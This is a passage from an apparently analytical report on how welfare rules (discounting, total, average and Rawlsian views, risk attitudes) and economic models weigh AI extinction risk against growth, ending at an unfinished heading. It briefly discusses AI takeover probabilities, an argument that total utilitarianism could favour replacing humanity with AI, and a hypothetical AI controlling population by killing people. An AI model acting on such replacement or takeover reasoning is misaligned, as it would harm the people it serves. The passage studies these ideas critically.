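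*Justifying Social Discounting* (2010) proposes discounting by rank instead of by date. The worst-off generation gets the largest weight, and each better-off generation gets the previous weight multiplied by a number β below 1. Suppose three successive generations have well-being levels of 10, 20 and 30, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Because each generation is better off than the last, the result is the same as under ordinary discounting. Now suppose an AI disaster lowers the third generation to 5. Ordinary discounting still gives that generation the smallest weight, so the total score falls by about 3.1. Rank discounting gives it the largest weight because it is now the worst off, so the score falls by 6.25, twice as much.

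The rule limits what a poor first generation has to give up, without favoring anyone for being born early. But it violates the Pareto principle in some infinite futures. If the first generation has a well-being of 1 and infinitely many later ones have 0, all the later generations come before the first in the ranking, so its extra well-being counts for nothing.

Rank discounting has a more practical problem if the assessor ranks people instead of generations. With β at 0.999999, a person with a million people below her gets 37% of the weight of the worst-off person, but someone with eight billion below her gets practically none. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, prove that for any fixed β, if we copy two populations enough times, the rule ranks the enlarged populations as leximin does.

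### Whether a poor generation should save

The Rawlsian rule has the opposite problem from the utilitarian sum, because it can require too little sacrifice from the present generation. Suppose three generations will each have a well-being of 10 if the first saves nothing, and 9, 20 and 40 if it saves a little. Maximin and leximin both reject the saving because it lowers the minimum from 10 to 9. Asheim and Zuber consider any case in which all generations would otherwise be equally well off and the present one can make a sacrifice that benefits every later one. They note that the utilitarian rule always requires the sacrifice if enough generations follow, while leximin never does.

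Arrow in 1973 and the economist Robert Solow in 1974 worked out what this means for economic growth. A society that starts poor and follows maximin stays poor, because escaping poverty would require sacrifices from people who are worse off than anyone who benefits. Solow remarked that the rule makes sense for a society that already has enough capital for a decent life, but gives no reason to build up that capital in the first place.

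Maximin can still require the present generation to make sacrifices. Suppose safeguards on AI would leave it with 9 units instead of 10 and prevent a disaster that would leave the third generation with 5. The minimum is 9 with the safeguards and 5 without them, so maximin requires them. But if the disaster would only reduce the third generation from 40 to 12, maximin gives no reason to adopt the safeguards, because that generation would still be better off than the present one. If an assessor expects AI to make later generations much richer, maximin will therefore give little weight to most of what could happen to them.

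Rawls did not apply the difference principle between generations, because later people can do nothing for earlier ones. If the worst-off generation lies in the past, no institution can now be arranged to its advantage. He proposed a separate just savings principle instead. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know which generation they belong to, and they choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Poor societies would save less than rich ones. The purpose of saving is to establish and maintain just institutions, and once these are secure, a society no longer has to add to its wealth.

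This answers Solow's puzzle but does not give an assessor a number. She could use it to argue that the present generation must not hand on courts, elections or a food supply that depend on AI systems nobody can control, even if the next generation will be richer. The principle covers what to leave to the next generation but does not require that there be one.

### Three ways to count people who may never live

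Most decisions about AI change who will be born, since they affect where people live and work and whom they meet. This makes it hard to say that a careless policy harmed anyone in the distant future, because different people would have existed under a better policy. The difference in who exists does not matter under an anonymous rule, which considers how well off people are but not who they are, as long as the number of people stays the same.

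When the number changes, the assessor has to decide what an additional life is worth. If a well-being of zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, there are three common answers:

- The total view adds up everyone's well-being, so any life above zero is an improvement.
- The average view divides the total by the number of people.
- The critical-level view subtracts a fixed number from each person's well-being before adding. A new life improves the outcome only if it is above that level.

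All three rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, so accepting the utilitarian rule does not settle which of them to use. In the example below, 10 billion people each live out their lives at a welfare level of 60. In Future A, an AI accident has left them healthy but unable to have children, so they are the last generation. Totals and critical-level scores are in billions.

| | Later people | Total | Average | Critical level of 20 | Minimum |
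|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | None | 600 | 60 | 400 | 60 |
| Future B | 90 billion at 50 | 5,100 | 51 | 3,100 | 50 |
| Future C | 990 billion at 10 | 10,500 | 10.5 | −9,500 | 10 |
| Comes first | | C | A | B | A |

On the total view, C, where nearly everyone's life is barely worth living, is better than B, where everyone lives well. Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the general result that, for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better.

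Under the average view, extinction (A) is better than survival (B), because the 90 billion additional good lives in B would lower the average from 60 to 51. That ranking depends on whom the assessor includes. If she also counts 100 billion past people whose average was 20, the average is about 24 in A and 35.5 in B, so survival ranks higher. The average view can also treat creating someone whose life is not worth living as an improvement. If everyone else is at −20, adding a person at −10 raises the average. Blackorby and colleagues find this result unattractive, and because they also reject the repugnant conclusion, they recommend a critical level above zero.

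A positive critical level has its own drawback, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the very sadistic conclusion. With the level at 20, a world of 10 billion people in torment at −50 scores −700 billion, and a world of 100 billion people at 10 scores −1,000 billion. The second world ranks lower even though every life in it is worth living. The choice of level can also determine whether extinction counts as a loss. If the assessor sets it at 55, the 90 billion later lives in B count against that future, and A ranks first.

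These choices greatly affect risk rankings. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of A by one percentage point, and B happens if A does not. On the total view, the expected gain is 45 billion units. If a person who dies early loses 30 units, this gain equals preventing 1.5 billion early deaths. With a critical level of 20, it equals preventing 900 million. On the average view that excludes past people, the policy does harm. Discounting matters just as much. If the later lives come 500 years from now, a pure discount rate of 0.1% reduces the total view's figure from 1.5 billion early deaths to about 900 million, and a rate of 2% reduces it to about 75,000.

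Asheim and Zuber extend rank discounting to populations of different sizes and show that it avoids both the repugnant and the very sadistic conclusions. Because the weights shrink, people at any one level can add only a limited amount to the total, however many of them there are. With β at 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 9, so a population at level 10 scores at most 90, whatever its size. Three people at level 60 score 146.

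The same limit means the rule can rank extinction above survival when the population is large. Suppose the critical level is zero and β is 0.999999999. The 10 billion people in A take up nearly all the weight, so A scores about 60 times the maximum total weight. In B, the 90 billion people at 50 are counted first and take up nearly all the weight, so B scores only about 50 times that total, and the rule ranks extinction higher. An assessor can reverse this only by bringing β even closer to 1, which makes the rule behave more like an ordinary sum.

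### The worst-off among everyone who ever lives

Maximin ranks A first in the table, and it would not rank B first however well off the later people were. Adding people to a population can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, so the absence of later lives never counts as a loss under the Rawlsian rule. If the later people in B had 1,000 each instead of 50, the minimum would be 60 in both futures, and maximin would rank them equally even though A ends in extinction.

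The rule does count the harm an extinction does to the people alive when it happens. If a disaster killed all 10 billion early and left each with a well-being of 30, the minimum would be 30 instead of 60. But a long future will probably include someone whose well-being is below 30, and an assessor who considers the whole future would then have to rank even the violent extinction above survival.

Leximin has to compare lines of different lengths, which it can do in two ways. In the version that Asheim and Zuber discuss, the assessor compares the two lines from the bottom up until the shorter one ends, and considers the extra people in the longer line only if the two are equal up to there. A single person at 60 then ranks above any population that includes one person at 59, however large and happy that population is. In an earlier version by Blackorby and colleagues, she first adds imaginary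 people at the critical level to the shorter line until the lengths match. If that level is 20, A gets 90 billion imaginary people at 20. Everyone in B is above 20, so B ranks above A and extinction counts as a loss.

This second version lets a Rawlsian assessor care about extinction, but it can rank a slightly larger population above one that is far better off. A million people at 1,000 rank below a million and one people at 21, because the imaginary person added to the first group to make the numbers equal has only 20. In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber describe a general choice between letting the welfare of one worst-off person decide the ranking and letting the welfare of enough better-off people decide it, and they propose rank discounting as a middle way.

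### Whether large future numbers should decide

On the total view with little discounting, future people can outweigh nearly everything else in a risk assessment. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future individuals matter but object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future generations. They argue that the result outweighs any harm to people alive now, and that such calculations draw attention to imagined catastrophes with "large hypothetical numbers" and away from harms that are immediate but harder to quantify.

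They have three more specific objections. First, the probabilities come from polls of experts about events that have never happened, so they are personal judgements, not frequencies like those of a coin toss. Second, assessors may overlook dangers that develop through a long chain of causes. For instance, violations of human rights could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. Third, adding up harms and benefits lets a large benefit elsewhere outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

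The expected harm from extinction can be finite even when future people count. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years. An AI system that adds a one-time 1% chance of extinction then causes an expected loss of 10 years of humanity's well-being. This harm is enormous, but an assessor can still compare it with others. She may not need to count future people to justify acting on it. A one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive today prevents 80 million expected deaths.

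Personal judgements about probability are also hard to avoid, as Harsanyi argued against Rawls. Giving an unmeasured risk no weight treats its probability as zero. When evidence is limited, it is better to report a wide range of probabilities and check whether the ranking changes within it. The complaint about long causal chains is valid, and it is a reason to include those chains in the estimate.

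The objection about rights is more fundamental, because changing the numbers does not answer it. All the rules considered here rank outcomes by well-being, so none can treat a right as a limit on what anyone may do for the sake of later benefits. An assessor who believes in such limits should apply them first and use a welfare rule only to compare the policies that remain. She still needs to say how likely a violation must be to rule out a policy.

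Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, accept calculations of expected harm in general but "strongly disagree" with extending the method to longtermism and to extinction from AI. They think it works well for showing how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. If such a pandemic came once a century and preparation halved the number of deaths, preparing the whole world would cost between $20,000 and $64,000 per death avoided, which is cheap by the standards of public health in rich countries.

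Forecasters can draw on many past pandemics, but no AI system has ever wiped out a species like ours. That is a good reason to trust estimates of extinction from AI less, but not to weight the harm differently. The two subjects are also not sharply different, since the forecasts of engineered epidemics discussed earlier rest on expert judgement about something that has not yet happened. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts can use the same welfare rule as an assessor who fears extinction, and disagree only about how likely extinction is and how much any policy would reduce the risk.

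### Whether AI systems count

The largest hypothetical numbers come from counting AI systems themselves. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (September 2026), argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humanity, because it counts the well-being of every being that can feel, whatever its species. If AI systems are sentient and can produce more happiness than people can from the same amount of electricity, total well-being is highest when they get all the resources. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary creature of this kind, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism.

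The problem remains even when sentience is uncertain. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that future AI systems can feel, and that if they can, 100 trillion of them would have a well-being of 50 each. Their expected total well-being is 50 trillion units, about ten times the total for everyone in Future B.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise in which AI systems get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. If well-being is proportional to resources, reserving that share for people would be almost no loss on the total view, and a ten-thousandth of the resources of many galaxies would be far more than humanity has now. The commentary argues in reply that nobody can control the outcome so precisely, and that if utilitarians had to choose between human survival and a vast population of happy AI systems, they would probably choose the AI systems.

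This is a strong objection to the total view, and also to the average view if the AI systems would be happier than people. It is weaker as evidence about the people who build AI. The commentary claims that a large fraction of them lean towards utilitarianism, but its evidence is mainly friendships, marriages and past careers. It also cites a researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

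The Rawlsian rule gives a utility monster no priority, because the monster is better off than everyone else, and it would protect humans if they were the worst-off. But if AI systems could suffer badly, they might be the worst-off, and the rule would then put them before any human. *Suicidal Compassion* recommends Eigenism, in which each person cares about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This avoids replacement but gives up anonymity. It would also give very little weight to people born in 500 years, whose connection to anyone alive is faint, and it would let the staff of an AI company favor their own country over the rest of the world.

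An assessor has to say whether she counts AI systems among those who can be harmed, whichever rule she uses. Some researchers use "x-risk" for threats to all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. If humans died out and contented AI systems replaced them, the loss would be total in terms of hx-risk but might be close to zero in terms of x-risk. A single figure for "existential risk" can therefore hide the most important value judgement in the assessment, which is whether AI systems count.

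### Future people's attitudes to risk

An assessor who has decided whom to count might still want to be cautious on behalf of future people. Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for others whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so by this rule, decisions that mainly affect them should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. She estimates that the most cautious reasonable attitude gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half.

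Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has concluded from this that a cautious assessor could prefer extinction to survival. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 60% chance of leading to a wonderful future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 20. A cautious assessor might instead start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement of 200, multiplied by the square of its probability. Survival then scores −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, which is worse than extinction. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to distrust such calculations about the distant future, not as advice.

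In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk does not support this calculation. He uses a lottery with 100 tickets. Suppose that, like many people, Ana and Ben take the certain $1 million in the first choice of Allais's example and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
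|---|---|---|---|
| First option | Ana $1m, Ben $0 | Ana $5m, Ben $1m | Ana $0, Ben $1m |
| Second option | Ana $1m, Ben $0 | Ana $1m, Ben $5m | Ana $1m, Ben $0 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the second option. But whichever ticket comes up, both options pay the same two amounts, just to different people. If Ana and Ben get the same well-being from money, the two options always give the same total well-being, so an assessor who applies a cautious attitude to the total, as Pettigrew does, has no reason to choose the option they both want. To respect their attitudes, the assessor has to work out how good each person's prospect is by that person's standards before combining the results.

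That method does not work for people who may never exist. Someone who is born in only some outcomes has no level of well-being in the others, so the assessor cannot calculate the value of her prospect. The assessor could enter zero for the outcomes where she is never born, as Chichilnisky and colleagues do in their sum. The zero is harmless there if it means only that a missing person adds nothing, but Mogensen does not find it credible as a claim about how well off that person is. The assessor could instead consider only people who are certain to exist, but then hardly anyone in the distant future would count.

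A third option is to judge each person's prospect on the assumption that the population she belongs to exists. Mogensen gives a case in which this also fails. Two gambles differ only in that, in one of three equally likely outcomes, the second adds a person whose life is worth living. With the squared probabilities used above, adding her lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because her addition gives two of the outcomes the same population. The method then groups those outcomes together, and caution is applied twice, once to each person's prospects and once to the populations.

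Pettigrew has replied that an assessor needs to justify to the people affected only her general attitude to risk, not each choice she makes with it. Mogensen answers that this would be a poor defense to offer Ana and Ben, who both wanted the other option. If he is right, an assessor cannot say she is cautious about humanity's survival out of respect for people who may never be born. She can still be cautious about the total, but she must defend that caution as her own value judgement.

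Another approach is to evaluate the kinds of society future people might be born into, which avoids having to put a value on the prospects of someone who may never exist. *Evaluating intergenerational risks* proposes a rule of this kind, a version of rank discounting that takes account of probability and covers cases where humanity may die out.

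## What economic models of AI extinction risk conclude under each rule

Economists who model extinction from AI usually represent the assessor's caution with one number, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives. In their models, a planner decides on everyone's behalf whether to allow an AI system that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone.

The planner needs a formula for flow utility, which is the well-being a person gets from a year's consumption. A common choice is

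u(c) = k + c^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

where c is consumption. As in the earlier formula for discounting money, θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Death scores zero, and the constant k sets how much better than that it is to be alive. If θ is 1, the formula becomes k + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being without limit. If θ is above 1, flow utility is bounded, because it can never exceed k however rich people become. Extinction then takes away all the well-being people have, while growth can add only what remains below the ceiling.

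### Growth in exchange for a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a planner should accept for faster growth. Jones is now on leave from Stanford and works at the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote this paper and a later one on safety spending before the move, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

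In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, roughly six times what she consumes in a year. Her expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth), less than the 10% gain, so the planner lets it run. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The planner stops the AI when the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

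| θ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no ceiling) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss starts at 12% and the planner never uses the AI at any of these values of θ. When θ is 2, the average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of flow utility, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7.

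Population size and the discount rate don't affect these results, because each multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor. A planner who holds the total view would therefore stop the AI at the same time as one who holds the average view.

Longer lives can justify much more extinction risk than extra wealth can, because additional years are not subject to the ceiling on how much well-being wealth can add. Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large extinction risks can be worth accepting, even for a planner who discounts later well-being very little.

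### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build the AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Platypus Economics explains that such a figure would follow if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, since together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At this value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

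The best budget also depends on how much risk the money removes. In the baseline case, a one-time extinction risk of 1% comes at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The planner should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, she should spend 8.3% a year.

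Future generations have no weight in these figures. Jones also considers a planner who counts one future generation, equal in size to today's population, and values each of those lives twice as much as the remaining life of an average living American.

| | Future generations get no weight | One future generation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending in the baseline case | 15.8% of GDP | 29.5% of GDP |
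| Average over 10 million simulations | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% of GDP |
| Simulations in which the planner spends nothing | 33.1% | 15.0% |

Counting the extra generation triples what is at stake but does not triple the spending, because each additional dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. The first column suits an assessor who counts only people alive now. It is also closer to the Rawlsian rule, which does not treat the absence of future lives as a loss. A planner who takes the total view would count many more generations and spend more than the amount in the second column.

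The simulations vary the size of the risk, the value of a life and the effectiveness of spending. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and safety measures barely reduce it. But a government does not know which simulation resembles the real world, and the average of each simulation's best budget is not necessarily the best single budget.

### Three planners in one formula

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare different social welfare functions directly in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their title refers to the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They describe three planners:

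- The Benthamite planner multiplies each year's flow utility by the number of people alive, as on the total view.
- The Millian planner leaves out the number of people, as on the average view.
- The Rawlsian planner uses the flow utility of whoever consumes least that year.

Under all three rules, the planner adds up yearly scores, weighting each year by the discount rate and by the probability that humanity still exists. This Rawlsian planner therefore counts extinction as the loss of every later year's minimum, unlike an assessor who looks for the worst-off person among everyone who ever lives.

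One formula for each year's score includes all three:

N^ν × u([c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ))

N is the number of people, ν sets how much that number counts, and μ sets how much the planner dislikes inequality. In the Benthamite case, μ = 1 and ν = 1. In the Millian case, μ = 1 and ν = 0. In the Rawlsian case, ν = 0 and μ approaches minus infinity.

At μ = 1 the planner considers only total consumption, regardless of who gets it. The utilitarian rule differs because it adds up well-being rather than consumption.

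The choice between the Benthamite and Millian planners changes only the discount rate. If the population grows at a rate of n a year, the Benthamite planner gives each later year extra weight at that rate, so the calculation is the Millian one with ρ − n in place of the pure discount rate ρ. For example, if the population grows by 2% a year, a Benthamite planner with a 3% rate acts like a Millian planner with a 1% rate.

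The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner would accept for AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year.

| | Discount rate of 1% | Discount rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 69% | 45% |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% |
| θ = 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% |

Switching between total and average utility therefore matters far less than θ. Lowering the discount rate has opposite effects in different rows. It makes the planner accept more risk if there is no ceiling, because the gains from growth keep accumulating, but less risk if there is one, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it.

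This equivalence holds only if AI does not affect population growth. An AI that could control the population would, under the Benthamite function, create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. Under the Millian function it would keep numbers low, by means that Growiec and Prettner think could include killing people.

### Why redistribution makes the rules agree

If planners can redistribute freely, a Rawlsian planner would move consumption from rich to poor until everyone had the same amount. A utilitarian planner would do the same if everyone benefits from consumption in the same way. The worst-off person then has the average consumption, so growth raises the minimum and the average together, and extinction ends both. The two planners therefore accept the same extinction risk.

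The rules can disagree sharply when redistribution is impossible. Suppose Ana consumes 5 times the subsistence level and Ben 50 times, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of that multiple. An AI system would multiply one person's consumption by ten but might immediately kill both. The table gives the highest extinction risk that a planner following each rule would accept.

| | Sum of well-being | Minimum well-being |
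|---|---|---|
| Only Ben gains, free redistribution | 40% | 40% |
| Only Ben gains, no redistribution | 29% | 0% |
| Only Ana gains, free redistribution | 15% | 15% |
| Only Ana gains, no redistribution | 29% | 59% |

If Ben keeps all the gains, Ana's level stays the same, so the Rawlsian planner has no reason to accept any risk. If Ana gets them all, the planner would accept a more than 50% chance of killing everyone. Growiec and Prettner leave inequality aversion out of their numerical results, so those results cannot show this difference.

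### Where the scale puts zero

Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% realistic. With these values, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. She accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. If the extinction risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, she never accepts the AI.

The 0.28% figure depends heavily on setting zero well-being at subsistence. Working backwards from the paper's tables gives a starting consumption of 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if the average person consumed $47,000 a year and could survive on $1 a year. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so faster growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model.

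A starting level of 16 times subsistence would reproduce Jones's figure of six. Using that level in the calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The choice of zero therefore matters more than whether the planner is Benthamite or Millian, and anyone who relies on the 0.28% figure has to defend that choice.

The paper also estimates how much the planner would pay to remove the risk completely, using a θ of 1. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, she would give up these shares of consumption every year, forever:

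- 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.
- 92% to prevent certain extinction after 100 years.
- 93.9% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later.
- About 25% if both chances are 1% instead of 10%.

These payments look less extreme once we account for growth. In an economy growing by 30% a year, giving up 87.5% of consumption sets consumption back about seven years. The payments are the most the planner would pay for complete safety. They are not recommended budgets, since real safety measures may remove only part of the risk.

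### The paradox of doom

If everyone might die, later benefits are less likely to reach anyone. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who acknowledge this risk become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

The effect of extinction risk on discounting depends on whose future the decision-maker cares about. A selfish individual discounts the future by her own risk of death plus the risk of extinction, and treats the two risks alike. A dynasty, meaning a family that cares equally about all its descendants, can replace members who die by having children, so individual deaths do not make it impatient as long as births keep pace. The risk of extinction does, because nobody would be left to have children. A society on the total view discounts at the same rate as the dynasty, while one on the average view does not give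 later years extra weight for having more people.

Suppose each person has a 1% yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, and the population grows by 0.5% a year. The last column shows the sum of the weights of all future years.

| | Discount rate if extinction risk is 1% a year | Discount rate if it is 2% a year | Total weight of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 2% | 3% | Falls from 50 to 33 years |
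| Society, average view | 1% | 2% | Falls from 100 to 50 years |
| Dynasty, or society on the total view | 0.5% | 1.5% | Falls from 200 to 67 years |

The future loses the most weight for people who care most about their descendants. This is a good argument about extinction risks that continue whatever people do, because preventing an AI disaster achieves less if something else will probably wipe out humanity soon afterwards.

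The argument is much weaker when the spending removes the risk that people have acknowledged. In Jones's model, doubling the initial risk from 0.5% to 1% raises optimal spending from 8.3% to 15.8% of GDP, and doubling the risk again to 2% raises it to 23.2%. Someone who denies the risk has no reason to spend anything on it. An assessor who keeps the risk from AI out of the discount rate, as discussed earlier, avoids the paradox.

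### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for more safety spending without modelling economic growth or relying on the value of future generations. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

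- At least five-ninths of the world's population would die in such a catastrophe. If everyone faces the same risk, the package lowers each American's chance of dying by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- For 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million per death, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

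About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is roughly $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis is a better basis for government policy than the claim that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Voters would reject the extreme sacrifices that this claim could justify for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk almost as much while requiring only sacrifices people would accept.

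Their estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which they defend by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. Almost all of the money would go to biological threats, and at most $10 billion to AI, so the calculation does not show what AI safety spending is worth on its own.

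The main calculation also excludes people outside the United States, who would be about 96% of the victims if everyone faced the same risk. Valuing their deaths the same as American deaths would multiply the benefit by about 27. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge the moral case for including them. Excluding them abandons anonymity and affects the result far more than most choices of discount rate.

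### Unequal gains, everyday harms and disputed probabilities

A model with one representative person cannot show disagreements between rich and poor. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so may be more willing to risk extinction for it. With θ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times a person's own yearly consumption if she consumes half the average, 6 times if she consumes the average and 13 times if she consumes double the average. If AI offers 10% growth with a 1% yearly extinction risk, the poorest of these three people and the average one want to use it, but the richest does not. If the risk is 2%, only the poorest wants to use it. A Rawlsian assessor who expects growth to reach the poor could therefore accept more extinction risk than the average person would.

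*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make the decision may be exceptionally willing to risk extinction, or may feel that competition forces them to.

Frequent harms barely appear in these models. AI fraud could be modeled as a small reduction in consumption, but the models would not show who lost the money or whether the victims were already poor. A planner therefore cannot use these models to decide whether to work on reducing fraud or preventing extinction.

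Shulman and Thornley also leave smaller catastrophes out of their main calculation. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. They think this benefit would justify the pandemic measures in their package even without any forecast of a catastrophe that kills billions.

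The models also need a probability of extinction, and experts disagree widely about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI). A group of forecasters with strong track records estimated 0.38%.

These estimates include the chance that powerful AI never arrives or never takes control, but a planner deciding whether to let AI take control needs to know the risk if it does. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the 0.38% figure by multiplying a 2% chance of an AI takeover by a 19% chance of disaster if one happens. Someone who held those views would refuse to let AI take control even under the recalculated limit of about 16%, because 19% exceeds that limit, although her overall estimate of 0.38% is far below it.

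## What current AI risk assessments weight, and how they could report the choice

Organizations that assess AI risks rarely write down a social welfare function. They follow a standard, law, company policy or severity scale, each of which already contains a way of weighing one person's harm against another's.

### Likelihood times impact

According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the EU's AI Act both define risk as likelihood combined with severity, much as engineers do.

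An assessor who measures impact by adding up everyone's losses of well-being gets the utilitarian ranking, but none of the three documents requires her to measure it that way. She could measure impact in dollars, which gives more weight to the well-being of rich people, or count only the damage to her own organization. Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm also departs from the utilitarian rule. Under that rule, each dollar goes where it prevents the most harm, so a large risk that nobody can reduce gets no money.

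Many organizations use a risk matrix that numbers bands of likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. Suppose each band is ten times the one below it, so that likelihood runs from 1 in 10,000 a year (band 1) to once a year (band 5), and severity from one death to 10,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths scores 3 × 3 = 9. Both risks have one expected death a year, but the matrix ranks the second higher for no stated reason. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend order-of-magnitude bands. Assessors who use them should add the band numbers instead, which gives both risks a 6, because multiplying two quantities means adding their powers of ten.

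### Thresholds for severe harm

AI companies' safety frameworks cover only the gravest harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, also concentrates on catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

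Such a document gives no weight to harms below the threshold, however many people suffer them. The $893 million that Americans reported losing to AI scams in 2025 is less than 1% of the damage OpenAI's framework is meant to address. The company may still act against fraud under its usage rules, so the zero weight applies only to the framework. The framework's rule is not Samuelsonian, even in the relaxed sense that includes the minimum rule, because a small gain for everyone would not change its result.

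The result also depends on how the assessor groups events. Fifty AI-assisted attacks that each kill 100 people kill 5,000 in total, but none reaches the threshold if she assesses each attack separately.

Above the threshold, a framework usually requires safeguards whatever the system's benefits, much like the limits on accident frequency discussed earlier. Anthropic loosened this requirement in its 2026 policy, which no longer commits the company to pause development over inadequate safeguards when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. The change takes into account what would happen if the company stopped and others carried on, which matters under any welfare rule, but it also makes the limit much easier to set aside.

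Some critics want to screen out the opposite end of the list. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public debate, discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and discuss "actual risks" instead. A risk register that followed this advice would give extinction no weight. Either screen can be sensible if another document covers what it leaves out, and an assessor who uses one should name that document.

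### Duties owed to each person

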